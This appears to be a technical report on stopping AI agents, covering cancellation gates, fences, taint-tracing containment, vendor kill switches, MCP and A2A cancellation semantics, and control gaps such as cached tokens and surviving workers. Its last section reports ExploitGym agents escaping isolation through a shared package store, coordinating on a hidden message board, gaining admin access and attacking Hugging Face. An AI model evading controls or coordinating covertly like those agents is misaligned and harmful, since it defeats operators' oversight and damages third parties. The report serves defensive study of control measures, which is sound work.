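- Once someone cancels a run, SoundGate refuses all further effects from that run and drops any it was holding.

Under the last rule, a worker thread that survives the cancellation can keep computing, but SoundGate rejects its order. Cancellation also takes priority over approval, so an order stays blocked even if a manager approves it a minute after the stop.

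The rule against repeats depends on how the company names its effects. The name "Refund for order 812" stays the same when a step runs again, so SoundGate detects the repeat. If the software generates a new name for each attempt, every repeat looks like a new effect and goes through. If two different orders in the same run share a name, SoundGate blocks the second one.

With SoundGate in place, none of the late or unapproved effects from the probes went through in any of the six frameworks, and the 1,200 live runs produced no effects during the pause. To check that the gate didn't obstruct legitimate work, Khan ran 20 τ-bench episodes with it and 20 without. SoundGate released all 20 actions submitted to it and added a median of 1.1 milliseconds to each, in episodes that lasted 30 to 40 seconds. To keep its record of releases and cancellations after a crash, SoundGate has to save each one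 to disk before it responds. In separate load tests, this raised the median to about 7 to 11 milliseconds.

Khan used a proof tool to confirm that SoundGate's decision logic follows the four rules when requests are handled one at a time. A model checker, which tries every possible order of events, found no violation among about 75 million states of a small version of the system. Another proof covered any number of runs and effects. These checks apply to a model of SoundGate, so Khan also gave the model and the real program the same 12 million random operations and found no difference in their answers. This comparison does not prove that the two always match. The checks also found real faults. In an early version, an agent could resubmit a held effect with the approval requirement turned off, and SoundGate would release it. A later approval would then have released it a second time.

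SoundGate works only if every tool that can cause an effect goes through it. The wrapper takes 22 lines of Python, but someone has to find all of those tools, which Khan considers the real burden of adopting the gate. A forgotten tool acts without being checked. Khan therefore also tested a stricter arrangement in which Linux blocks a tool's network connections to anything except SoundGate. A forgotten tool then fails with an error the first time it tries to act, and someone is likely to notice. Files and other local channels need their own restrictions. Khan tested these restrictions on Linux but built nothing equivalent for other operating systems.

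A brief gap remains even when every tool call needs permission first. Suppose SoundGate releases an order just before 14:00 and the operator cancels the run at 14:00. The request may reach the supplier just after the cancellation, and SoundGate can't recall it. Santos-Grueiro found a similar gap in Kafka. After cancelling a run, an operator should therefore wait for the result of every released call before treating the run as stopped.

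Actions that take effect in stages create another problem. A card payment may first reserve the money and later collect it, and each stage needs its own release. If the operator cancels the run between the two stages, SoundGate blocks the collection but the reservation remains, so someone has to undo it.

Khan, the preprint's only author, wrote the probes, SoundGate and the tests of SoundGate. The probes don't need access to a language model, so other people can repeat them cheaply. The probes tested particular versions of the frameworks, and later releases may fix some of the failures.

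### One scheduled effect, three kinds of stop

One comparison in Zhu and Wang's 17-case test suite shows whether cancellation, the root cut (which retires the agent's authority) or the fence stops an effect the agent has already scheduled.

In each version, a worker process starts and reports that its effect is ready. The controller then sends a cancellation, which the worker acknowledges before it submits the effect. Only the other measures differ between versions.

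| Measures used | Cases | What happened to the late effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation only | 2 | Accepted in both |
| Root cut without a fence | 1 | Accepted |
| Root cut and fence | 2 | Refused in both |
| Root cut and fence, after the ledger restarts | 1 | Refused |
| Root cut and fence, with an attempt by a process that has out-of-date records | 1 | Refused |

The case with a cut but no fence shows why the cut alone isn't enough. For the purchasing agent, it would be like marking its authority as withdrawn in the company's central records while the order database still accepted its orders.

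The last row covers the common risk that a program keeps its own copy of the permissions. A second process had loaded the records before the cut and tried to perform the effect afterwards. The ledger read the current records under a lock before allowing or refusing the effect, so the old copy did not affect the result.

The remaining cases mostly tested the protocol's accounting and verdicts. All 17 cases had the outcomes Zhu and Wang had specified. They also wrote a separate checking program and gave it 44 falsified records, whose checksums they had recalculated so the files looked intact. The program rejected all 44.

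One or two cases per row can be enough when the test fixes the order of events and leaves nothing to chance. It is less clear whether the result carries over to outside systems, because the effects were harmless records in a local test system and no outside provider took part. A bank might install its fence late, or might check authority some time before it commits a payment, and the suite can't detect either problem. Zhu and Wang also didn't test token revocation or process exit for comparison, and treat them only in theory.

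### Stopping only the work that a fault has reached

The stops in these two experiments apply to one run or one source of authority, which may not match how far a fault has spread. Suppose the company divides purchasing among several agents, and the one that compares prices lists a $900 laptop at $90. The ordering agent reads the list before anyone notices the error. Stopping only the price agent won't prevent the wrong orders, and although stopping every agent will, it also stops the agent that pays invoices, which never read the list.

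*Airlock* describes a system that traces which tasks read a bad output, directly or through other tasks. A program on each host, the site daemon, carries all messages and outside actions for the agents there and logs what each agent reads and writes. A central controller combines the logs into a graph, with an arrow from each output to the tasks that read it. When an alert identifies a bad output, the controller follows the arrows from it and marks a task as tainted if it read that output or anything from a task already tainted. Unless a task declares which of its inputs it used, the system assumes it used all of them.

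The controller can then apply six controls. It can later lift a hold on:

- a task;
- everything a task sends out;
- a single queued message or scheduled effect.

It can also permanently revoke:

- one task's permission to send anything out;
- access to a particular target or agent, which the receiving side enforces;
- a credential.

Each hold works like a dispatch switch for a single task or message. Revoking a credential corresponds to the credentials switch, and blocking access at the receiving side is a kind of fence.

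The default response, **full quarantine**, pauses every tainted task and blocks whatever it would send out. The more selective **minimum cut** searches for the set of controls that blocks every path from tainted work to a protected effect, such as an order or a device command, with the smallest estimated interruption to healthy work. In the purchasing example, the minimum cut might remove only the ordering agent's permission to place orders, so the agent could still answer questions from staff.

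A control also has to arrive in time. When the controller plans the cut, it relies on a control only if

t + β + L < d

where t is the current time, β is an allowance for planning, L is the expected time for the control to take effect and d is the earliest time at which the unwanted effect could commit. The researchers set β to 50 milliseconds and L to 400. If an order could commit 300 milliseconds after the alert, the controller can't count on a control that may need 450. It then adds a broader hold on everything leaving the tainted work.

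Because agents keep working while the controller plans, the system applies the minimum cut through a procedure called fence-then-prune:

1. **Fence.** The controller applies a first version of the cut and holds new output from every task that the fault could still reach.
2. **Confirm.** It waits until every affected host has confirmed the controls and it has read each host's log up to that confirmation.
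3. **Prune.** It recalculates the cut and lifts the holds that are no longer necessary. Before each release, it checks that tainted work still can't reach a protected effect.

The guarantee against further tainted effects begins only when the second step ends. In the main tests, reaching that point took a median of 0.18 seconds, and one run in ten took 0.55 seconds or longer.

### The smart-home tests

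*Airlock* tests these responses on a smart-home service across three sites. An assistant answers questions and sometimes switches a desk lamp. A planning agent gives the assistant a schedule with a wrong entry. The assistant keeps a shared memory of its conversations, so reading the schedule taints all its later answers. A separate automation agent never reads the schedule and operates two other devices every five seconds. The following figures are averages over five runs in which the alert came 15 seconds after the assistant began serving users.

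| Response | Tainted lamp commands after the alert | Tainted answers | Commands from the healthy automation agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Block the faulty source's output | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Stop the faulty agent's team | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Block all devices | 0 | 33 | 0 |
| Full quarantine | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Minimum cut | 0 | 32.6 | 10 |

Blocking the source achieved nothing here because the assistant had already read the schedule. When the alert came before the assistant read the schedule, blocking the source prevented every tainted command and kept all 45 answers correct. The simplest response can therefore be the best if the alert comes early enough.

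Full quarantine did no better than stopping the team, so these figures don't support tracing over stopping the team when a fault stays within one team. The minimum cut kept the assistant running, but none of its answers was correct. The researchers had classed answers as unprotected, so the controller was not instructed to stop them. A company that would rather give no answer than a wrong one should classify answers as protected or use full quarantine.

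Tracing had a clearer advantage in 54 runs of workflows that involved several teams. Stopping the faulty agent's team prevented all tainted effects after the alert in only 15 runs, while full quarantine and the minimum cut prevented them in all 54. Full quarantine saved a median of 83% of the healthy work that was at risk, and the minimum cut saved 100%. However, the average difference between the two across 48 matched runs was 4.3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. A simpler version that held tainted outputs and effects without pausing any agent also succeeded in all 54 runs and saved a median of 94%. In these workflows, knowing who had read the bad output mattered more than calculating the best cut. The calculation helped most when the fault spread as fast as the test allowed. In ten such runs, the minimum cut saved all the healthy work and full quarantine saved 54%.

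Another 161 runs used language models and real lamps. The agents prepared meeting rooms from a shared calendar, and in most runs the researchers inserted a false booking. The model that read the booking accepted it every time. With either response in place, no wrong lamp command or room announcement went through after the alert. The home-control system's history confirmed that none of the 704 held commands had switched a lamp. When the false booking entered at the main planner, the minimum cut let the assistant answer five of six questions correctly, while full quarantine stopped it from answering at all. The minimum cut is therefore more useful when a fault affects only part of an agent's information.

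The researchers also tested the controls built into existing software, using the same workflows and faults. Cancelling the faulty agent through A2A prevented all tainted effects in 12 of 42 runs. Cancelling every agent did so in all 42 runs but saved none of the healthy work that was at risk. LangGraph can return to a state saved before the fault and rerun the work, which prevented tainted effects in all 18 runs with this kind of fault. But the reruns repeated 25 outside actions, so if the purchasing agent recovered this way, it might order some laptops twice.

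Cancelling a whole LangGraph run also prevented every tainted effect in those 18 runs, which seems to conflict with Khan's finding that cancelled LangGraph tools can still act. Timing probably explains the difference. Khan cancelled while a blocking tool was running. In *Airlock*'s workflows, agents had issued only 1 of 76 preventable effects when the late alert came, so cancellation had almost no running calls to interrupt. A control that passes a test between tool calls can still fail to stop a payment already in progress.

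### Control delay, scale and alerts

The 400-millisecond planning figure in *Airlock* came from early trials. In the main runs, the 99th-percentile latency for a control command to the busiest site was 2,299 milliseconds, almost six times the planning figure. He and Yu's figure of 12.4 milliseconds, from a single workstation, is therefore a poor guide to delays in a system spread over several hosts.

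Whether 2.3 seconds is too long depends on what the agent is doing. In the smart-home service, the first preventable lamp command came a median of 7.6 seconds after the late alert, which left enough time to stop it. An agent that makes a payment every second could make two more before the stop command arrived.

The researchers also added a 4-second delay, which raised the median time before the guarantee began to 6.17 seconds. The minimum cut still prevented all tainted effects after the alert, but a version that ignored deadlines let one through in 1 of 12 runs. That single run is the only evidence from the hosts themselves that planning around deadlines makes the system safer.

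The system failed a larger test with 63 agents. The controller couldn't process the logs quickly enough, and when the agents ran on 63 simulated sites, typical delays were 52 to 91 seconds. The guarantee never began in the 22 runs, and tainted effects got through in 21 of them. The controller did report these incidents as "indeterminate" and lifted no holds early. The researchers put the current design's limit at roughly ten agents on three hosts.

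In most of the comparisons, the system also knew exactly where the fault began. A real alert may report only a symptom, such as a strange order, so the controller has to trace the cause. In 36 test runs where the controller had only a symptom, it always ranked the symptom first and the true source second. Containment that started from the symptom missed other branches affected by the same fault. In the workflow where the main plan was wrong, it failed in all 9 runs.

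Tracing can also mark too many entries, because it records what an agent read, not whether the agent relied on it. In a trial with three coding agents, three pieces of outdated text led the system to mark 11 of 22 entries on a shared board as tainted. A company would need a way for someone to review and clear such entries, which the system doesn't yet have.

### Checks at the commit point

In all three sets of experiments, stopping the agent or its source was unreliable, but checking the effect worked. Khan's SoundGate checks just before a tool acts, and Zhu and Wang's fence checks at the system that accepts the effect. *Airlock*'s gateway checks its controls as it commits an action, holding the same lock that incoming stop commands use, so a stop command can't arrive between the check and the commit, as it can with SoundGate. The gateway's protection ends when it passes the action to the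 device, so a payment would need an equivalent lock inside the bank's software.

None of the experiments tested such a lock at another organisation. The researchers controlled the receiving end each time, whether a log, a local record or a lamp. The results are therefore weak evidence about the purchasing agent's 3 payments and 2 delegated jobs, which outside organisations control. No experiment closed all four switches together, included a human operator working under pressure, or used an agent that was trying to get around the stop. Until a company can test how its bank or suppliers respond, it has to rely on what they promise in their documentation.

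## What products and protocols document about stopping and revoking

Most companies don't write the software that issues and checks their agents' credentials. If an operator revokes the purchasing agent's token at 14:00, the issuer and every system that receives the token determine when it stops working. Public standards specify how revocation should work, and vendors describe their own stop controls, but these are statements rather than measurements. Two of the vendors promise more in their launch announcements than in their detailed product pages.

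### Revoking a token

Many agents get their credentials through OAuth, a family of standards that lets one program act on another system with limited permission and without a password. The issuer, called the authorization server, often gives the agent an access token and a refresh token. The agent presents the access token with each request. That token usually lasts minutes or hours, and when it expires the agent uses the refresh token to get a new one. If the operator revokes only the access token, the agent can replace it a second later, so the operator has to revoke the refresh token as well.

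*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation*, a 2013 specification known as RFC 7009, defines the request for revoking a token. The client (here, the purchasing agent's runtime) sends the token to a dedicated address at the issuer, and the issuer invalidates it. Issuers must support this for refresh tokens and should support it for access tokens. In internet standards, "should" marks a recommendation that a designer may depart from for good reason. When a refresh token is revoked, an issuer that supports revoking both kinds should also invalidate the access tokens from the same grant.

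Two rules in RFC 7009 make emergency revocation harder. First, the issuer accepts a revocation request only from the client it issued the token to. A control plane outside the agent therefore needs the client's own credentials or a separate administrator function, which RFC 7009 doesn't define. Second, the issuer returns the same success code whether it has revoked the token or never recognised it. An operator who pastes in a token with the last character missing gets a success message while the real token keeps working.

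### How the receiving system checks

Revoking an access token changes the issuer's records, so it has no effect at a supplier that doesn't check them. Many access tokens are self-contained: they carry the agent's permissions, an expiry time and the issuer's digital signature. The supplier can check the signature and expiry time without contacting the issuer. This is fast and works even when the issuer is down, but a supplier that relies on this check will keep accepting a revoked token until it expires.

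The alternative is introspection, which a second OAuth standard, RFC 7662, defined in 2015. The supplier sends the token to the issuer, and the reply includes whether the token is active. Checking every request takes time and makes the supplier dependent on the issuer, so a supplier may cache each reply for a while. RFC 7662 permits this but warns that it leaves a period in which a revoked token still works.

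### The exposure window

The exposure window is the time after the operator's command during which a receiving system may still accept the token. For a system that checks revocation, the upper limit is

W = min(T, r + c)

where T is the token's remaining life, r is the revocation delay (the time until the issuer starts to report the token as inactive) and c is the longest time for which the receiving system reuses an earlier answer. If the system never checks revocation, the window is simply T.

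The purchasing agent's token has 45 minutes left at 14:00, so T is 2,700 seconds. Suppose that the revocation delay is 5 seconds.

| How the supplier checks the token | Exposure window | Latest time the supplier accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| Introspection for every request | min(2,700, 5 + 0) = 5 seconds | 14:00:05 |
| Introspection with a 60-second cache | min(2,700, 5 + 60) = 65 seconds | 14:01:05 |
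| Signature and expiry time only | 2,700 seconds | 14:45:00 |

The cache can add as much as a minute. If the supplier checks the token at 14:00:04, one second before the revocation takes effect, the issuer reports it as active and the supplier can rely on that answer until 14:01:04. If the supplier's gateway and the ordering service behind it each cache answers for 60 seconds, and the service gets its answers from the gateway, the limit rises to 125 seconds.

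The agent's 14:30 retry fails at suppliers in the first two rows and succeeds at suppliers in the third. If the token had only 30 seconds left at 14:00, it would expire before a 65-second window ended, so the limit would be 30 seconds.

The hardest of the three quantities to know in advance is r. A supplier can state its cache time in a contract, and anyone who holds the token can usually find out when it expires, but r depends on the issuer's load and on whether the issuer is reachable. If the issuer responds that its revocation service is unavailable, RFC 7009 requires the client to assume that the token still exists, so the 5 seconds start only when a later attempt succeeds.

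The formula gives the latest time a system can accept the token, but the effect may come much later. If a supplier takes up to d to commit an order after accepting it, the order can take effect as late as W + d after the command. An order that arrives at 14:01:04 and passes because of a cached answer might wait in the supplier's queue overnight. The formula doesn't apply to the 3 payments, for which the bank won't check the token again, or to the 2 delegated jobs, which never used the token.

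### Credentials made from a revoked one

An agent may already have used its token to get other credentials. A supplier's website might have exchanged the token for a login session with its own expiry time, or a subagent might have received its own token. The agent might also have created an API key, a long-lived credential for programs, often with no expiry date.

RFC 8693, the OAuth standard for exchanging one token for another, treats the exchange as a one-time event that doesn't closely tie the new token to the old one. An issuer may revoke the new token when the old one is revoked, but the standard leaves that to each implementation.

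The agent's window is therefore the longest window of any credential it can still use. Suppose that at 13:50 the purchasing agent used its token to open an eight-hour session at a supplier and to create an API key. Revoking the token at 14:00 ends its use by 14:01:05 at a supplier with a 60-second cache. If nothing links the session to the token, the session lasts until 21:50, and the API key works until someone finds and deletes it. Zhu and Wang's protocol avoids this problem by labeling every permission with the grant it came from. Ordinary session cookies and API keys often carry no such label, so the company needs to record each credential when the agent creates it.

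### AWS: a deny-all policy on the agent's role

AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, describes a procedure that can start automatically when monitoring finds an agent behaving unusually. It has three steps, in this order:

1. Save a snapshot of the agent's memory, active sessions and pending operations.
2. Attach a policy that denies everything to the agent's role, which is the identity it uses for AWS services.
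3. Broadcast a quarantine event, so that workflows that depend on the agent can switch to a safe fallback.

AWS lists stopping the process without revoking credentials as a common mistake, because the agent can then restart with the same identity and permissions. Adding a deny-all policy to the agent's role works sooner than waiting for a token to expire, because AWS evaluates the role's current policies when a request arrives. The new policy therefore blocks temporary credentials that the agent already holds.

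The policy covers only what the role does in AWS. If the purchasing agent has a supplier's token in its memory, the supplier will still accept that token. Unlike token revocation, the policy can also be reversed. Temporary credentials for a role can last up to 12 hours, so if someone detaches the policy at 16:00, any unexpired copy becomes usable again. The company should keep the policy in place until every credential issued before the stop has expired.

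As explained earlier, the operator should close dispatch before the snapshot. The list of pending operations would help account for in-flight work, but AWS describes no step that cancels those operations.

For the fallback in the third step, AWS suggests circuit breakers, which are parts of a workflow that detect when the agent is unavailable and send its work elsewhere. If the work goes to a second purchasing agent, the 12 queued laptop orders may still go out. AWS recommends requiring authorization from more than one person to restore the agent.

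### Okta: three components to disable

Okta sells software that manages the identities of employees, programs and AI agents. Its product for agents has a feature called a kill switch, in which an administrator manually disables the agent's record, then the application linked to it, then the authorization server that issues its tokens. According to an Okta support article current in June 2026, an agent can't get new tokens once all three are disabled, but existing tokens remain valid until they expire unless an administrator revokes them.

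If the purchasing company follows only those three steps at 14:00, the 14:30 retry still has a valid token. Revoking the token is a fourth step, and the exposure window applies to it. The article doesn't explain what an agent can still do if the administrator completes only one or two of the steps. It also doesn't mention any other agents that use the same authorization server. Disabling the server probably stops them from getting tokens too.

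Nothing triggers the procedure automatically. Okta told customers who need a fast response to set up monitoring alerts and keep written instructions for the administrator. It listed automatic triggers as a planned feature. The delay before revocation therefore includes the time for someone to read an alert, sign in and find three settings, which could easily be longer than r + c.

### MuleSoft: blocking the agent at the model gateway

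A company can cut the agent off from its language model instead of withdrawing a credential. Without replies from the model, the agent can't choose another step, but work it has already started may be able to continue.

MuleSoft's *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents* documents such a control in Omni Gateway, the company's software for passing requests from agents to models. One policy, Rogue Agent Detection, flags suspicious behaviour. A person reviews the flag and can quarantine the agent. A second policy, Agent Kill Switch, then refuses the agent's requests at each model proxy (a checkpoint in front of a model) where it is installed.

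For the control to work, an administrator has to install both policies on each proxy, because an agent can still reach its model through any proxy that lacks the second one. Both policies identify the agent from a field in its token. They have to read the same field, or the agent that the first policy flags may not be the one that the second policy blocks. The feature works only on gateways that customers run themselves.

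By default, the detection policy waits an hour after flagging an agent before it sends another alert about the same agent, type of anomaly and verdict. If a reviewer wrongly dismisses the first alert about the purchasing agent at 13:10, the same behaviour at 13:40 might not trigger a new one. Administrators can shorten the interval to 60 seconds.

MuleSoft's launch post describes a much broader product than its documentation does. The post offers a stop for one request, one session, one agent or an entire tenant (a customer's separate area of the system). It also claims that the stop covers every model proxy at once, that neighbouring agents will refuse the quarantined agent's requests, and that automated retries become "completely inert". The documentation describes a quarantine for one agent and a block at the proxies that have the policy. It gives no instructions for stopping a single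 request, a session or a tenant, so a customer should ask MuleSoft to demonstrate those options before relying on them.

Blocking the model would still leave several ways for the purchasing agent's actions to take effect. If the model's last reply before 14:00 proposed three orders, the runtime can place all three before it next needs the model. The scheduler can retry the failed call at 14:30 without using the model. Suppliers will also continue to accept the agent's token, because the quarantine procedure does not revoke it.

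MuleSoft also promises that a single Restore command returns the agent to the exact state it had before the stop. This is convenient after a false alarm of a few seconds, but after a longer stop the 12 queued tasks would still need rechecking before they start.

### CrowdStrike: what had shipped by late November

The security company CrowdStrike launched its AI Kill Switch on 3 November 2026 as part of Falcon Guardian, its product for monitoring AI agents. According to the announcement, an administrator can terminate a running agent, prevent it from launching again on a chosen computer or group of computers, and cut off its access to the customer's network. The product logs each action.

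The first action is narrower than its name suggests. CrowdStrike's software stops the agent "first at the Gateway, and soon on the endpoint". The announcement therefore described termination on the endpoint, the computer where the agent runs, as a future feature.

CrowdStrike's endpoint termination feature had probably not reached customers by the end of November. The company's product page, *Secure AI agents everywhere they operate*, as it stood on 28 November, describes the AI Kill Switch as a way to cut off access to chosen models and providers at the gateway, and doesn't mention ending a process on the endpoint. An undated report, DQ Channels' *CrowdStrike introduces AI Kill Switch*, lists endpoint termination as planned.

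The same product page also listed stops by agent type as "coming soon". Until they are available, an operator who wants to stop the purchasing agent at the gateway may have to block its model or provider, which would also interrupt other agents that depend on the same model or provider.

In a second release, CrowdStrike (2026) argues that tools that watch only network traffic can't stop an action on the endpoint, and that they "go blind" when an agent runs a local model. The company is arguing for combining several controls in one product, but the point applies equally to a stop that works only at the gateway, because an agent with a model on its own computer sends no requests to the gateway.

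Cutting the agent's network access would also block calls to suppliers from that computer. The announcement doesn't mention tokens, so a copy of the agent's token on another machine would still work.

Ariel Parnes, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, raised a different objection in Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents*. He compared the product to a brake, since the driver still has to know when to press it. He thinks the hard part is identifying the right agent in time and proving afterwards what it did. Mitiga sells security services, so Parnes has a commercial interest here, but a fast stop does little if the operator needs 20 minutes to work out which agent placed an order.

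### What an MCP server must do with a cancel request

The Model Context Protocol has two kinds of cancellation with different obligations. The first applies to an ordinary request, such as a price lookup, where the client waits for the response. The Model Context Protocol (2026) specification of 28 July recommends but does not require that a server receiving a cancellation stop processing the request, free the resources it was using and send no response. The preceding draft allows a server to ignore the cancellation if it doesn't recognise the request, has already finished it or can't cancel it.

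The rule against responding can hide a completed order during an emergency stop. Suppose one of the purchasing agent's 5 running calls places an order just as the cancellation arrives. The server follows the specification and withholds its response, which would have contained the order number. The agent's records then show a cancelled call, and the operator has to ask the supplier whether an order exists.

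The second kind applies to tasks, where a server answers a slow request with a task ID. The July revision moved tasks from the core specification into an optional extension (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Under the extension's rules, the server must acknowledge a valid cancel request, but it decides whether and when to stop. The task may still show "working" after the acknowledgement and may later show "completed", so the acknowledgement proves only that the server received the request.

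These rules also make the effect of a broken connection hard to predict. According to the Model Context Protocol draft, a server using the protocol's web connection must treat a disconnection as cancellation of an ordinary request. But under the Model Context Protocol documentation described earlier, a task survives a disconnection. Ending the runtime's process at 14:00 would therefore signal cancellation of a price lookup sent as an ordinary request, but leave a bulk order running as a task. The server decides for each request whether to create a task, so the company can't be sure in advance which will happen.

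A client may delete all its data about a task as soon as it sends the cancel request, without checking the outcome. This saves storage in ordinary use, but in an emergency it would discard the task ID, which the operator needs to find out whether the work stopped. The runtime should keep the ID and continue checking the task's status, starting promptly because the server may delete the task after a time limit that it sets.

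Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* explains that, in a server using the protocol's official Ruby library, cancellation gives a tool a signal. A long-running tool has to check that signal and exit by itself, because the library doesn't forcibly end the tool's code. Khan measured the same dependence on cooperation in agent frameworks.

The Model Context Protocol documentation for that library also describes a case in which the caller sees a cancellation error while the server runs the request to completion. The library can't guarantee the order in which a request and its cancellation reach a server over the web, because it sends them on separate connections. If the cancellation arrives first, the server doesn't yet know about the request, so it may ignore the cancellation and then carry out the request.

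### What an A2A agent must do

The Agent2Agent protocol, through which the purchasing agent delegated its 2 jobs, has a single command for cancelling a task. Google Cloud's programming reference, *Package lf.a2a.v1*, describes the command only as cancelling a task in progress. The command returns a record of the task, which can give the caller more information than MCP's empty acknowledgement.

Redpanda, a data company, documents the same operation in its command-line tool as *rpk ai agent a2a task cancel* and describes it as cooperative. If the agent has already finished the task, the tool returns the final state unchanged. The call also has a time limit. If it expires before the agent answers, the operator has only stopped waiting and doesn't know what happened to the job.

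The protocol also allows cancellation requests to be refused. Its list of errors, which General Intelligence Systems reproduces, includes TaskNotCancelableError. TaskNotFoundError means that the task ID doesn't match "an existing or accessible task". An operator who receives that error can't conclude that the task is gone, because it may still be accessible under an identity that the operator no longer has.

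Google Cloud requires the caller of the cancel command to have a credential with one of two permissions. A recovery credential for an agent hosted there therefore needs one of them. The company should choose the narrower one, because the other covers Google Cloud services in general.

### Coverage of the four switches

In the following table, "unsaid" means that the documents describe nothing for that switch. The product may still have such a feature.

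| Source | Admission | Dispatch | Credentials | Downstream operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Partly covered: dependent workflows can send their work elsewhere | Unsaid | Covered for the agent's AWS role; unsaid for credentials at other companies | Unsaid: the snapshot records pending operations, but no step cancels them |
| Okta | Unsaid | Unsaid | New tokens covered; existing tokens excluded unless an administrator revokes them | Unsaid |
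| MuleSoft | Unsaid | Partly covered: refuses new requests to the model; excludes proxies without the policy | Unsaid: blocks the agent's identity at the proxy but describes no revocation | Unsaid in the documentation; the launch post claims that other agents refuse new requests |
| CrowdStrike | Partly covered: prevents a relaunch on chosen computers | Partly covered: cuts off the model at the gateway; endpoint termination was still planned | Unsaid | Unsaid for accepted work; a network cut blocks new calls from the agent |
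| Model Context Protocol, ordinary request | Unsaid | Unsaid | Unsaid | Partly covered: the server should stop, but may ignore a request it can't cancel |
| Model Context Protocol, task | Unsaid | Unsaid | Unsaid | The server must acknowledge the request; any duty to stop is excluded |
| Redpanda and Google Cloud on A2A | Unsaid | Unsaid | Cancelling needs a valid credential at Google Cloud; revocation unsaid | Partly covered: the caller can request cancellation, but the agent may already have finished |

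None of the four products documents a way to hold tasks that the runtime has already accepted, such as the purchasing agent's 12 queued tasks. Blocking the model prevents steps that need a new reply, and removing a credential makes some calls fail, but the runtime keeps dispatching tasks from the queue. A company that buys any of these products still has to build a dispatch switch in its own runtime.

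The last column is the weakest because, although the protocols let a company ask for work to stop, none of the vendors describes how to find out what happened to a payment or order that another system had accepted. Combining products doesn't fill that gap. Even if Okta removed the agent's tokens, MuleSoft blocked its model and AWS denied its role, the 3 payments would still settle.

### How long revocation takes

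None of the four vendors gives a measured revocation delay. AWS aims to isolate an agent "within minutes" of detecting a problem, MuleSoft describes its quarantine as instant, and CrowdStrike promises to cut off access rapidly. Okta gives no time. No one appears to have published an independent measurement of how quickly any of these products stops an agent.

The nearest figures are those already given for He and Yu's prototype and for *Airlock*. Both sets of researchers measured their own system, and the *Airlock* figures are for control commands, not token revocation. The *Airlock* delays show how much a delay can grow under load. In pilot runs, the 99th-percentile delays at three sites were 187, 307 and 329 milliseconds, but in the main runs the delay at the busiest site was about seven times the highest of these.

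A company without a measured value for r should plan with a cautious one. If it reads "within minutes" as five minutes, and a supplier caches answers for 60 seconds, the exposure window for the purchasing agent's token is 360 seconds. The supplier might accept the token until 14:06, and all 12 queued tasks could have placed their orders by then, so the company's own dispatch switch has to hold those tasks until then.

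## Incident reports: what stopping did and did not end

Incident reports contain the measured times that the vendors' documents lack, because investigators reconstruct events from logs. The reports can show that a stop failed and how, but not how often stops fail, since companies rarely publish a report about a stop that worked. They also can't show how another design would have done in the same situation.

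The most detailed case is the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they all fetched software packages from the same internal Artifactory store. They used the store to post messages to each other, reached the internet through it and attacked Hugging Face.

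OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) the same day. It worked from about 1,300 agent transcripts and a copy of the message board, and found that roughly 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack.

### The first stop, 5 to 7 July

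OpenAI passed up an earlier chance to stop. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. Late on 4 July, heavy agent activity took the store out of service, and responders investigating the outage found that agents had gained administrator access.

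On 5 July OpenAI took the store offline, preserved its data and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt store came online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July. New research workloads no longer received the login that many earlier ones had shared, and the store blocked some kinds of request. METR adds that OpenAI paused some evaluations and that, by OpenAI's account, the rebuild erased every message on the board. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and the first agents in METR's data started at about 21:00 UTC that day.

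OpenAI therefore closed the credentials switch, put a partial fence in the store and closed admission for some evaluations. According to a log entry, the rebuilt store refused three attempts to reach outside addresses at 12:56 UTC on 6 July. OpenAI doesn't identify who made them. They may have come from research work that nobody had paused, from work that survived the pause, or from responders testing the new block.

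### How the message board came back

*Airlock* uses this episode as an example of a stop that failed, because halting the experiments and wiping the store "did not end it" and newly started agents built a new board within two days. The primary reports support that sequence, but they also show that the new board appeared after OpenAI had approved the restart, so the halt did not fail while it was in force.

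OpenAI dates the first message on a new board to 16:01 UTC on 8 July, about 19 hours after the first agents in METR's data started and almost 63 hours after the rebuilt store came online. Agents had already reached the internet at 00:06 that morning.

The failure was in reopening admission. Wiping the store removed the old messages, but the new agents didn't need them. OpenAI had trained their model while the earlier board and the internet connection existed, and believes this training reinforced the habit of using improvised channels. METR found that agents set up two boards on 8 July, and that the agent that started the main one didn't know about the other. A review of saved state before a restart should therefore include the model itself if its recent training might have taught it the behaviour that led to the stop.

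The people who approve a restart also need to know what the stop was for. Responders had identified the message board on 27 June, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response in early July did not see its significance. They fixed the weakness they knew about, and the experiments then restarted at full size, with at least tens of thousands of agents, according to METR. Reopening admission for a few dozen agents first would have been easier to reverse, although we can't tell from this case whether so small a group would have revealed the problem.

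Revoking the shared login had limited effect because the credentials switch cannot block requests that carry no credential, and the rebuilt store still answered some of them. On 9 July, the store issued anonymous users access tokens valid for a year.

A shared login also makes it impossible to stop one system alone. If the purchasing agent and the invoicing system use the same login at a supplier, revoking it stops both, and the supplier's log may not show which of them placed an order. Each agent should have its own identity, and preferably each run should too.

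### What ended the attack on Hugging Face

The attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI didn't stop it because the company didn't yet know about it. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment. All eleven agents that METR ranked as the main coordinators had exited by early that day. METR suspects that an outside process killed them, but it doesn't know why and didn't examine the ends of their transcripts.

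The attack continued after it lost its coordinators. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that Hugging Face could reconstruct 7,677 actions on 11 July, 3,892 on 12 July and 1,130 on 13 July. The surviving agents could carry on because the credentials and tools were on the message board, where they stayed available even if the agents that had posted them were stopped. Agents had also installed a program on some of Hugging Face's servers that checked for new commands every five seconds, and ending an agent at OpenAI did not remove it.

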